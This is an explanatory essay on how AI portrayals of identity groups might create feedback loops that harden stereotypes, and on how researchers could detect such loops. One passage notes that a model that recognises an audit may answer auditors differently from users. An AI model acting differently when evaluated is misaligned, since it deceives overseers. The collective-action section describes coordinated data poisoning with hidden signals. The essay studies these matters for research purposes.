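LLaVA described the photographs, named the emotions and judged the gender of the people in the new pictures, so its own associations could have affected every measurement. However, the fall in Asian faces is too large for small errors to explain. It shows how a minority can disappear from a portrayal just because a description omits a person's identity and the next model falls back on its usual choice. If published, these pictures could become training data and start a data loop.

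### What do people choose to publish?

Experiments so far have mostly fed outputs back into training automatically, but people usually choose which outputs to post. Suppose a model portrays women as caring in 60 per cent of its stories, and each user asks for two stories and publishes one. If users choose a story with a caring woman whenever they get one, such stories will make up 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, of those published. If the next model learns only from the published stories, and its users choose the same way, the share will rise to 97 per cent.

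The same process can weaken a stereotype. If users prefer the woman who isn't caring, the share of women who are caring falls from 60 to 36 per cent and then to 13. If users are evenly split, the share stays at 60. So selection strengthens a stereotype only if users' preferences favour it on balance. But a strong preference in either direction reduces variety, and a model that portrays hardly any women as caring would also misrepresent them.

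Ferbach and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that training new models on selected outputs from earlier ones pushes the new models towards whatever the selectors prefer, even if nobody intends to teach them that preference.

Developers can deliberately select training examples to reduce bias. Wang and colleagues had a model write four continuations of each news article. They scored each one on fluency and similarity to the article's real continuation, and took more examples from the disadvantaged group. Of the five methods they tested, this one reduced political bias the most on the news task. In a related approach they call algorithmic reparation, Wyllie and colleagues chose training examples so that each batch represented different combinations of identities. This reduced the unfairness that the loop had caused.

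With both methods, someone must decide what a good output or a fair share is, and Wang and colleagues warn that badly chosen rules could introduce new biases. Training data that developers generate on purpose carry a similar risk. Le Jeune and colleagues found a link between non-binary characters and the arts, and a developer who had a model write training stories could pass on that link unless someone checked the characters' jobs and asked for more engineers and nurses.

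### When the group changes and the data do not

Keeping old human data helps prevent collapse, but it can also leave a model's portrayal of a group out of date. Suppose women's share of engineers doubles from 15 to 30 per cent. If 90 per cent of a model's training text describes the old situation accurately and 10 per cent describes the new one, women will be 16.5 per cent of the engineers in that text. A model that reproduces its data perfectly will portray the profession almost as it was before the change.

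Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge that their analysis assumes human data stay the same over time, and that researchers may need to measure bias relative to a changing population instead. Without current information about the group, a developer could not tell whether a portrayal had become more stereotyped or the group had become less like it.

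## When would the whole loop harden a group?

The whole loop would harden a group if models exaggerated how common a trait is among its members, members became more like the exaggerated description, and later models learned from their changed behaviour. Nobody has observed all three steps in one identity group. Theorems, simulations and experiments on parts of the loop suggest what hardening would require and what could prevent it.

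### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about predictions whose use changes the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use that model. Standard theory assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model people use.

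Acting on such predictions can make them true or false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Suppose a job board predicts what percentage of women will apply for engineering jobs, and shows them more of the advertisements when it expects more to apply. Ten per cent apply if it predicts zero, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the share who apply by half a point. The board first predicts 10 per cent, and 15 per cent apply. It retrains and predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent apply.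 With further retraining, both numbers approach 20 per cent, where the prediction matches the outcome.

An engineer who checked the model at that point would find no error. But if the board had advertised as though it expected every woman to apply, 60 per cent of women would have applied. No one could learn this from the data collected at 20 per cent, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A company can make accurate predictions by learning what people do, or by steering people towards what it predicts.

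Retraining converges here because a one-point change in the prediction changes the outcome by only half a point, so each round halves the distance to 20. If the outcome changed by more than a point, each round would move the prediction further from 20. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that, more generally, retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the model's error rises away from its lowest point, and β how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. The condition requires that people not react too strongly to the model, and that the best model be clearly better than the alternatives and not very sensitive to small changes in the data.

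Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that this framework does not adequately capture Hacking's looping effect. One likely reason is that D(θ) describes changes in data but not in categories. A model may change how women behave, but the theory doesn't represent people revising their idea of what women are like. The basic version also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, although people who have lived with a stereotype for ten years may react differently from those who have just encountered it.

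### Five kinds of feedback

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five kinds of feedback according to what a system's decision changes.

| Kind | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
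| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended news changes a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system records about people | A user's viewing history fills up with the videos a platform recommended |
| Outcome | The result the system tried to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |

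Only individual feedback directly changes what members of a group are like. Sampling, feature and model feedback can change how a system portrays the group even if its members stay the same.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users from two groups, one of which was less interested in a particular video. Users left if the platform did not recommend the video to them, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89, although nobody's interests had changed. When recommendations could instead influence interests, keen users became keener and the others lost interest, which widened the gap between the groups. In one simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but feedback from its members' clicks corrected the error.

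### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group have some trait, such as enjoying cooking, and that a model exaggerates whatever is more common in its training text. If a share *s* of the people in the text have the trait, the model attributes it to a share *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²) of the people it describes. A temperature of 0.5 has this effect on a choice between two answers. For 60 per cent, the result is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent.

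What happens next depends on the training text and on how members react:

- **Nobody changes.** Members ignore the portrayal, but 30 per cent of the text for each later model comes from the previous model.
- **Members conform.** All the text describes real members, who close a tenth of the gap between themselves and the portrayal in each round.
- **Members move away.** All the text describes real members, who move away from the portrayal by a tenth of the gap in each round.

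| Round | Portrayal if nobody changes (per cent) | Group if members conform (per cent) | Group if members move away (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 69 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 74 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 76 | 61.9 | 58.2 |
| 10 | 78 | 72.2 | 53.6 |
| 20 | 78 | 86.2 | 51.3 |

If nobody in the group changes, this is only a data loop, in which the portrayal hardens but the group stays at 60 per cent. The portrayal levels off near 78 per cent because most of the text still describes real people. If models wrote half of the text, the portrayal would level off at 90 per cent.

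If members conform, the group itself hardens. Two members picked at random differ in the trait 48 per cent of the time at the start, but only 24 per cent of the time after 20 rounds. The share of members with the trait keeps moving towards 100 per cent, where the model's description would finally be accurate. A researcher who first compared the model with the group at that point would find nothing wrong. Adding the 30 per cent of model text speeds up the change, so the share reaches 78 per cent after ten rounds instead of 72.

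If members move away, the group drifts towards a 50–50 split, where it is most varied and the model has no majority to exaggerate.

Conformity alone would not harden this group. If the model portrayed 60 per cent as 60 per cent, members would have no gap to close. Developers can therefore weaken the loop by making models reproduce the proportions in their data. Taori and Hashimoto did this by overfitting a language model, which means training it until it matches its training examples unusually closely. Its levels of toxicity and repetition then became much more stable.

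Among other simplifications, the example treats all members alike, gives them no other source of ideas about themselves, and assumes that each model learns only from up-to-date text. It also assumes that members can't leave the group or hide the trait. The reaction rate of a tenth is a guess. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people closed about 9 per cent of the distance between their personality ratings and the chatbot's after one personal conversation, but the chatbot's personality was not a stereotype of any group.

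### When users' preferences change too

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest formal match to the whole loop. In its theory, a model offers users several outputs, and users tend to pick the one that best fits their preferences. The next model learns from those choices. Users' preferences then drift towards the new model's typical output, which affects what they pick next.

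If the model learns only from users' picks, it can end up producing a single output, and its users can end up wanting nothing else. The researchers call this "winner lock-in". Many different outputs could win, and one with a large enough early advantage will. If developers mix in enough data from a fixed outside source, the system instead settles at the same mixture of outputs wherever it starts. Suppose a story generator begins with a small surplus of devout Muslim characters and its readers come to expect them. Under lock-in, secular Muslims could vanish from its stories. A steady supply of writing by a wide range of Muslims would prevent this.

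Wei and colleagues tested the theory on image generators and the language model GPT-2, using simulated preferences. The theory is also about what users want to see, which may differ from how they live.

Users can also influence models by choosing between them. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with 90 per cent of it coming from Democrats for one model and 90 per cent from Republicans for the other. On new questions that divide the parties, the two models chose different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the type of model.

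The 90 per cent split was deliberately extreme, and with gentler training two types of model differed on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions. Pooling feedback also reduced disagreement. In a test with one small model, it fell from 32 to 4 per cent when both copies learned from the whole population. Törnberg and colleagues only simulated the full cycle of choosing, training and choosing again, and did not test whether the models changed anyone's politics. If the models did change people's politics, each party's supporters might come to resemble a model that had learned from them.

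Training on user feedback may be riskier than training on a model's own text. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that when models learned repeatedly from model-written text, their traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When a trait did grow, the text tended to collapse into repetitive fragments or strings of emoji, which a developer would notice. But a trait could easily grow if a company kept updating the same model on feedback that rewarded it. Restarting from the original model in each cycle prevented this growth.

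### What decides which way people move?

**Plausibility.** In the hot chocolate experiment, a label moved people only in the direction they already leaned. This is a problem for the worked example, because the group can reach 86 per cent only if many of the 40 per cent without the trait acquire it, and those members are the least likely to believe the portrayal. A portrayal might instead make keen cooks more enthusiastic and either have no effect on the rest or put them off cooking, as in Pagan and colleagues' simulation of changing interests. The average could then rise without the group hardening, because its members would be more divided.

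A stigmatizing portrayal may lead people to hide a trait rather than lose it, as patients with schizophrenia may have done when they stopped reporting that they heard voices. Flattering stereotypes may harden a group more easily because people have less reason to object to them.

**Rewards.** Pagan and colleagues call it "adversarial feedback" when people react strategically to get a better decision. If a college publishes its admission rules, applicants may study harder, which changes their abilities, or practise for the entrance test, which may change only their scores. Theories of such behaviour usually assume that people change their data whenever doing so would leave them better off overall. People can often change their records more easily than their lives, so rewards will probably affect how a group is portrayed before they affect the group itself.

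Suppose a benefits office uses a model that is more likely to classify applicants as blind if they carry a white cane. A partially sighted woman who rarely uses her cane might bring it to the assessment. Her record would then fit the stereotype, although her daily life hasn't changed. If she had to attend an assessment every week, she might start carrying the cane all the time.

**Rival descriptions.** Family, friends and older media also tell people what their group is like. Suppose that in each round of the worked example, these influences also move conforming members a tenth of the way back to 60 per cent. The group then levels off at 75 per cent instead of rising towards 100. If the other influences are twice as strong as the model, it levels off at 67. But older sources often contain the same stereotype, in which case they would add to the model's effect.

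Competition between AI companies could also provide rival descriptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, a measure of how much a company can change its users' data on average by changing its algorithm. In one simple theory, a monopoly has the most power, and two companies with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch. Competition may offer less protection against stereotypes, since different companies' models share many of them.

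### Can a group push back?

Members of a group can also change a model on purpose by coordinating the data they give it, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2023 that even a small collective can succeed. Its members add a rare signal, such as a hidden watermark in a picture, to their data and pair it with the label they want the model to learn. If they supply a share α of the training data, and the signal occurs in a share ξ of ordinary data, the model will give that label to data with the signal at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α of the time. A collective that supplies 1 per cent of the data, with a signal that otherwise occurs once in 10,000 cases, would succeed at least 99 per cent of the time.

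This result assumes that the company's model fits its data perfectly, though weaker versions hold without that assumption. It also helps only people who use the signal. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies a way for some members of a minority to help the whole group by changing the labels on their own data to make a company's model fairer. In a small demonstration on the paper's project page, *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*, changing six labels reduced a measure of unfairness by over 75 per cent and hardly affected accuracy.

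Other campaigns use ordinary behaviour. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that music fans coordinate their activity on streaming platforms so that the platforms recommend more emerging artists. Karan (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives*, mentions people who publish favourable articles about themselves so that language models will associate their names with good things. An identity group could similarly publish articles about members who do not fit the stereotype.

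Disagreement within the group could weaken such a campaign. Karan found cases where a collective succeeded on its own but lost up to 75 per cent of its effectiveness when a second collective acted at the same time. As the dispute over "Hispanic" showed, members of a group may disagree about how others should describe them, so two campaigns to change a model's portrayal might well conflict. Hidden labels also make a campaign harder to organise.

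### Norms that shift without retraining

A portrayal can also spread through a society while the model stays the same. *Technohybridism* divides this social loop into four stages: a model generates a wording, people select it, they use it in their own communication, and it persists. Most generated text fails at one of the later stages, and text that nobody reuses has no social effect.

Suppose a charity asks a chatbot to write profiles of its disabled volunteers, and the chatbot describes each of them as "inspiring". Staff like the word and keep it. By the criteria in *Technohybridism*, it becomes a norm once editors add it to profiles that lack it, staff expect one another to use it, or the charity puts it in a template. Volunteers may then start to tell their own stories as triumphs over adversity to fit the template. At first, only the portrayal has hardened. The group would harden too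 if volunteers came to live or see themselves in more uniform ways as a result.

The charity's template matters more than any one employee's choice of words, because every later profile follows it. Other charities that use the same chatbot will receive similar suggestions, so they may all change their profiles in the same way without consulting one another. Even if charities replaced only 5 per cent of their remaining older profiles with the new kind each year, the new kind would make up 40 per cent of profiles after ten years.

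*Technohybridism* is a conceptual paper, and the evidence it cites is strongest for changes in people's use of single words. Yakura and colleagues report that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release, and that people pick up a chatbot's words after brief exposure. *Technohybridism* finds no evidence yet of changes in the concepts people use, which would matter more to an identity group.

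People may also drop a word when they learn where it comes from. After commentators identified "delve" as typical of ChatGPT, it became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints. Geng and Trotta think authors changed how they selected and edited the chatbot's text. Disabled volunteers might also object to "inspiring" if it became a well-known chatbot cliché, but they would first have to notice how many profiles used it.

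## How could such a loop be detected?

Researchers could test for the whole loop by randomly assigning members of a group to see different AI portrayals of it, measuring whether the members change, and checking whether models trained on their later writing change too. Nobody has done this. Each existing method tests one or two links, and many can produce results that look like a loop but have another cause, such as a wider definition of the group.

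### What would researchers have to show?

Researchers would need evidence that each step in the loop occurred, from the first portrayal to the changed model, and that each step caused the next. They would also have to show that members of the group encountered the portrayal or that a system treated them according to a label. All of this evidence must concern the same group and the same trait. If one study finds that chatbots make women write more formally, and another finds that newer models portray women as more caring, the two findings don't establish a loop, because they concern different traits.

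The effect will often shrink as it passes through the loop. Suppose a portrayal moves members of a group by 0.1 standard deviations, half of this change shows in their writing, and their new writing makes up a fifth of the training text about the group. A model that reproduced its data exactly would then shift by only 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers who look only for a change in the final model, and don't study the earlier links, could easily miss a real loop.

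It is also easy to see a loop where there is none. Suppose that over five years women describe themselves as more and more caring, and chatbots increasingly portray them that way. At least four other explanations are possible:

| Rival explanation | What might have happened | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A political movement changed both women's views and the text that models learn from | Randomly give women different portrayals |
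| Wider use of a label | People began to call more kinds of behaviour "caring" | Ask about the same specific behaviour every year |
| Changed reporting | Women became more willing to describe themselves as caring | Compare their answers with how they spend their time |
| Models tracking real change | An ageing population led women to do more care work, and models learned from accurate accounts of it | See whether women who never use chatbots changed as much |

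The order of events helps only a little. If women changed before the portrayals did, the portrayals can't have started the change. But if the portrayals changed first, a common cause may have affected the models sooner. Checking a model's accuracy doesn't help, because a model that helped produce the data can still fit them well.

### More diagnoses without more symptoms

Autism counts show how widening a label can look like a change in people. The American rate that Hacking cites for 2006, 57 per 10,000 children, is almost 13 times the early British rate of 4.5. But he suggests in the London Review of Books essay that the early figure may still be about right for "core" autism. If so, both rates could describe the same 10,000 children, of whom four or five would have core autism and more than 50 others would be counted only under the wider definition.

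Hacking contrasts autism with obesity, which doctors can measure with scales and a fixed formula. When obesity rates rise under that formula, people have become heavier. Autism has no such measure, so a rising count may not mean that people have changed.

*Autism phenotype versus registered diagnosis in Swedish children* (2015) dealt with this problem by measuring the symptoms separately from the label. Over ten years, the number of autism diagnoses in the national patient register rose steadily, but the share of children with autism symptoms on a standard questionnaire showed no trend. According to the Swedish news site Akademiliv (2015), the researchers said diagnoses had probably risen because the criteria had become broader, more people were seeking help, and professionals knew more about autism.

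The growth in Stockholm fits this explanation. *Epidemiology of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review of autism counts, reports that between 2001 and 2011 the rate of autism without intellectual disability rose from 1.4 to 11 per 1,000 children, while the rate with intellectual disability rose only from 2.8 to 3.4. Doctors seem mostly to have extended the label to children they would not have diagnosed before.

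Even counts from the same year can differ greatly between places. Global News reports that an American survey of eight-year-olds in 2022 found 9.7 autistic children per 1,000 in Texas and 53.1 in California. Children in the two places are unlikely to differ that much, so differences in local services and records probably explain much of the gap.

Which people receive a label can also change. According to *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, new adult diagnoses in the UK rose from 0.6 to 6.4 per 10,000 people a year between 2010 and 2023, and women overtook men. A survey comparing adults newly diagnosed in 2010 with those newly diagnosed in 2023 might find different average traits even if no individual had changed.

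Chatbots could likewise spread a broader idea of ADHD without anyone's attention getting worse, so a survey would have to ask about specific behaviour as well as the label. The Swedish findings don't rule out a looping effect, because Hacking's claim about autism is about how people live with the diagnosis, not which symptoms they have.

### Random assignment

The most reliable way to test whether people take up a portrayal is to decide at random who sees which one. Ordinary records can mislead because the people a system treats differently may already have differed. For example, if a job board shows engineering jobs to women it predicts will be interested, those women may apply more often than other women because they were already more interested.

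*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that replaces the system's predictions with random ones. The job board would treat a random half of the women as interested in engineering and the other half as uninterested. If the first half applied for engineering jobs more often than the other half, by more than chance could explain, the prediction must have affected the outcome.

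Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had placed some recommended clothes at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect in the men's data was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where an effect exists but the sample is too small to detect it reliably.

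Their test compares averages, so opposite reactions can cancel out. If a portrayal makes half of a group more like the stereotype and the other half less like it by the same amount, the average stays the same even though the group has become more divided. A test for hardening would therefore also have to compare how much members of the group differ from one another.

An earlier method, described in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024), assigns predictions in a fixed pattern and swaps the pattern at regular intervals. It then checks whether each kind of case becomes more or less common in step with the swaps, since changes with outside causes, such as a new law, should not follow this timetable. The method still reported an effect up to 20 per cent of the time in simulations that had none, and it missed weak effects when the intervals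 were short. People may take years to change how they see themselves, and few companies would keep assigning deliberately wrong labels for that long.

A hold-out group is more practical over long periods. Fybish and Susnjak describe how an organisation can shield some people from a model's influence, for example by giving some patients standard care whatever the model predicts. A video platform could give 1 per cent of its users an unpersonalised feed for several years. Comparing these users with the rest would help test Talaifar and Lowery's suggestion that recommenders keep people from changing.

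Outsiders can run some experiments without a company's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) studied more than 80 people who installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The extension recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. A similar extension could randomly edit a chatbot's descriptions of a group, though researchers would also need surveys, since clicks don't reveal how people see themselves.

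Most uptake experiments have measured people within minutes or days. Researchers testing for hardening should question participants again after six months or a year, when a temporary effect would have faded. Randomly assigning individuals also has a weakness, because participants talk to one another and those who don't receive the stereotype from the researchers may get it from a friend who did. Assigning whole schools or workplaces to the same portrayal reduces this problem but requires more participants.

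### Launches, withdrawals and cut-offs

Companies often release a feature in one country before another, which creates something like an experiment. Suppose a chatbot starts remembering its users in Norway in January and in Sweden in July. Researchers ask women in both countries how well stereotypically feminine traits describe them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between January and June, the average rises from 50 to 54 in Norway and from 50 to 53 in Sweden. If women in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the feature would account for one point of Norway's rise. If Swedish women showed the same extra rise after July, coincidence would be less likely.

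Sudden model withdrawals are less useful as evidence. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash. People still using the older model probably already differed from other users, and any later change in them might reflect distress at losing it rather than the end of its influence on how they saw themselves.

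Researchers can sometimes detect a loop from existing records, even when nobody has varied the system on purpose. Suppose a college's software warns staff about every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 50 per cent. Those students drop out more often, but they were at higher risk before the warning. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if the software always gives the same prediction to students with the same records, researchers generally can't use the data to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the risk.

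They found three exceptions:

- **Random variation.** If the software adds some chance to its predictions, similar students receive different ones, and researchers can compare them.
- **A cut-off.** Students with predicted risks of 49 and 51 per cent are nearly alike, but only those at 51 per cent trigger a warning. This comparison reveals the effect near the cut-off. It applies to other students only if the warning affects everyone equally.
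- **An unusually complicated prediction.** Suppose the true risk rises in a straight line with absences, while the software's predictions follow a curve. If actual drop-out rates show traces of the same curve, the predictions probably caused them. Researchers must already know that the true relationship is simpler than the software's.

All three methods work only if the college has kept a record of the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation of a real drop-out warning system in Wisconsin that used this approach. If the warnings helped students, some of those predicted to drop out should have stayed in school, making those predictions false.

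Researchers have already used the cut-off method to measure the effect of a position on a page. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on a study of search advertisements in which the top position brought 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second, an increase of 21 per cent.

*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses changes over time to estimate how strongly a platform steers what people watch or buy. The method works only if people's choices vary for reasons unrelated to the platform and the platform's algorithm responds enough to that variation. For example, a World Cup might lead many people to watch football for a month. Researchers could then estimate how much the algorithm's response kept them watching after the tournament. If the algorithm hardly responded, the records would contain too little information to make that estimate.

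### Has the group changed?

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, is the best way to find out whether a group has hardened. Researchers can ask members how similar they feel to a typical member and how well the group's stereotypical traits describe them, then track the average and spread of the answers.

Surveys that question different people each time can't distinguish changes in individuals from changes in who belongs to the group. Suppose 100 members rate a trait at 4 on average, and then 50 newcomers join who rate it at 7. The average rises to 5, although nobody has changed their rating. This misleading result is especially likely in identity groups that are growing, such as people who call themselves non-binary.

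A panel can show that a group has hardened, but it can't show that AI was the cause unless researchers also know what each person encountered. Participants can donate that information. In *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026), 18 people installed a browser extension that recorded a week of their normal behaviour, then two weeks in which it suggested searches. The records stayed on the participants' laptops until they chose to submit them. A study of identity could record chatbot conversations in the same way, although people who know they are being recorded may avoid sensitive subjects. Volunteers may also differ from other users. All 18 participants came from one university, and 12 were men.

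### Has the portrayal changed?

Researchers can check whether the portrayal has changed by giving successive models the same prompts. They need many prompts because small differences in wording can change the answers. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that Google's LaMDA gave different answers to nearly identical questions about family, depending on whether the questions used words such as "important" or "unimportant". With only one prompt, researchers could mistake the effect of a single word for a change in the portrayal.

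Johnson's method combines the results from sets of differently worded prompts, then compares the full range of a model's answers with people's answers in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Such comparisons can help distinguish a hardened portrayal from an accurate one. If the share of women among the engineers a model describes rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the real share does the same, the model's output may just reflect the real change.

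Auditors should also keep some prompts secret, because developers could train a model to do well on published ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised a well-known psychological test in Lee and Lai's study, and a model that recognises an audit may answer auditors differently from ordinary users. Audits also can't show why a portrayal has changed, because developers may have given the new model different instructions even if its training data were the same.

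Researchers can measure older portrayals with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector based on the words near it. Words used in similar contexts therefore have similar vectors. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues used embeddings trained on text from different decades of the twentieth century to trace stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities in the United States.

Suppose that in text from the 1950s, the word "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.6 to words such as "she" and "woman", and 0.3 to words such as "he" and "man". Its gender score is the difference, 0.3. If the similarities in text from the 1990s are 0.5 and 0.4, the score has fallen to 0.1, and nursing has become less associated with women. Researchers could calculate the same scores for text written before and after chatbots became common.

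Garg and colleagues found that such scores followed real changes in the share of women in different occupations. This supports the measure, but it also means a rising score may reflect a change in women's jobs rather than a stronger stereotype. Embeddings also mostly capture average associations, so two collections of text could give "nurse" the same score even if one described many kinds of nurses and the other repeated a single description. The collections must also contain similar kinds of writing, since a set of novels and a set of job advertisements would differ for reasons unrelated to time.

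### Who wrote the text?

ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 is a rough dividing line, because people wrote most earlier text without a chatbot's help. If descriptions of deaf people become more uniform after that date, deaf people may have changed, hearing writers may have borrowed phrases from chatbots, or chatbots may have written the descriptions. Other events after 2022 could also have contributed.

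Supervised writing, such as handwritten exam essays, would help distinguish between these explanations, as would recordings of unscripted conversation. If deaf people's supervised writing stayed as varied as before, the change would probably be in what others published about them.

Watermarks and other provenance marks could identify text that came directly from a model. They can't identify an idea that a person took from a chatbot and put in their own words. A study of uptake needs to find that kind of influence, so provenance marks are more useful for detecting a data loop.

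Developers could test for a data loop by training two copies of a model. One would learn from all the available text, and the other from a version with human writing in place of any model-written text. If only the first copy described deaf people more narrowly than earlier models did, the model-written text would be the likely cause. If both did, researchers would have to look for a change in what people write.

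Each version would need several training runs, because chance alone makes models differ. Detectors' mistakes would also make the difference between the two versions harder to measure. Training the largest models this way would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably have to use smaller ones, which may not respond to the data in the same way.

### How many people would a study need?

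The number depends mainly on the size of the effect. Suppose a study compares two equal groups and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of people in each group is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group. Because the formula squares *d*, an effect one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many people.

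| Difference (standard deviations) | People per group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | Effect of one openly persuasive conversation |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | Lower end of the usual effect of teachers' expectations |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | Effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | A still smaller shift |

A stereotype that occasionally appears in ordinary replies may have an effect nearer the bottom of the table than the top. If a study with a few hundred participants found no effect, that would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

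Gower-Winter and Krempl derived a sample-size formula for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone applies for an engineering job. It is based on the chi-squared test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain. If 10 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other apply, the formula gives about 1,880 people per group. At that size, an average result would only just count as significant, so the study would detect the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,840 people per group.

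Detecting changes in variety also requires large samples. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, detecting a 5 per cent fall in their standard deviation would take about 3,000 people per group. Assigning whole colleges instead of individuals requires an even larger sample, because students at the same college tend to resemble one another. With 50 participants from each college and a correlation of 0.02 between their answers, the study would need about twice as many people (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

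### A study that could find no loop

One suitable subject is the link between non-binary people and the arts, which appeared in stories written by all 23 models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested. A study could examine whether this portrayal makes young non-binary people more interested in creative careers, and whether their writing then passes the association on to later models.

1. **Assignment.** Researchers recruit 4,300 non-binary people aged 18 to 24 and randomly give each of them one of two chatbots for a year. One is an ordinary chatbot. The other is identical except that its non-binary characters and career examples have the same range of jobs as real non-binary people. Nobody receives a stronger stereotype than they would have encountered anyway.
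2. **Exposure.** Participants donate their conversations, so that researchers can count how often careers or non-binary characters come up.
3. **Uptake.** Participants rate their interest in different careers at the start, after six months and after a year. Researchers also record the courses and jobs they apply for. A final survey six months later checks whether any effect lasts.
4. **Data.** At each of the first three surveys, participants write 500 words about their working lives and plans, under supervision and without AI.
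5. **Later models.** Researchers take a small language model and train ten copies on each group's writing from the end of the year. They then ask every copy for thousands of stories and compare the jobs of the non-binary characters.

Only the first chatbot differs systematically between the two groups. If the later models also differ by more than chance explains, the original portrayal must be the cause, so the study tests the whole chain as well as each step. Supervising the writing keeps the chatbots' own text out of the training data, where it would create a data loop.

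To conclude that the loop is absent, researchers must decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter. A statistically insignificant result is not enough, since a small study can easily produce one. They might choose limits of 0.1 standard deviations for career interests and 2 percentage points for the share of non-binary characters who work in the arts. If the plausible range for each difference lies entirely within these limits, the study has found no loop large enough to matter. For career interests, this requires about 1,710 people per group, or 2,140 if a fifth of them drop out.

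Such a result would apply only to this trait, these chatbots and this length of time. It would not rule out slower effects, or effects that reach both groups through employers, friends and other media. If the later models did differ, the study would show that a loop can occur under these conditions. But commercial models learn from far more varied text, which might eliminate the effect.

### What only companies know

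To test whether a loop has occurred outside an experiment, researchers would need information that AI companies rarely publish:

- what each user saw, and which label the system had assigned at the time
- when each model or feature reached each country
- the results of internal experiments and the behaviour of hold-out groups
- which texts went into each model's training data, and how much weight each source received
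- copies of older models, so that auditors can test them alongside new ones

Donated records can show some of what users saw, but not a label that a system never displayed. The most direct test of whether a particular group's writing changed a model would be to repeat the company's training run without that writing, which outsiders can't do.

Some of this evidence will be lost unless companies keep it. When an advertising system changes a user's label from "female" to "male" and saves only the new label, nobody can later work out whether the old one changed what the user did.

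## When is reshaping a group wrong, and who should set the categories?

Classifications can help people as well as harm them, so proof that an AI system had changed a group would not by itself show that anyone had wronged its members. Philosophers have suggested that the wrong might lie in losing control over one's identity, lacking concepts for one's own experience, belonging to an unjust category, or losing equal standing with other people.

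### When a label helps

In his London Review of Books essay, Hacking writes that people classify others for many reasons, including to help potential suicides and to admire geniuses. He defends bureaucracies against critics who treat their power as always bad, since school bureaucracies direct children with developmental problems to extra help. He also sees a moral benefit in biological explanations because they relieve people of blame, for example by attributing overeating to a chemical imbalance rather than a moral failing.

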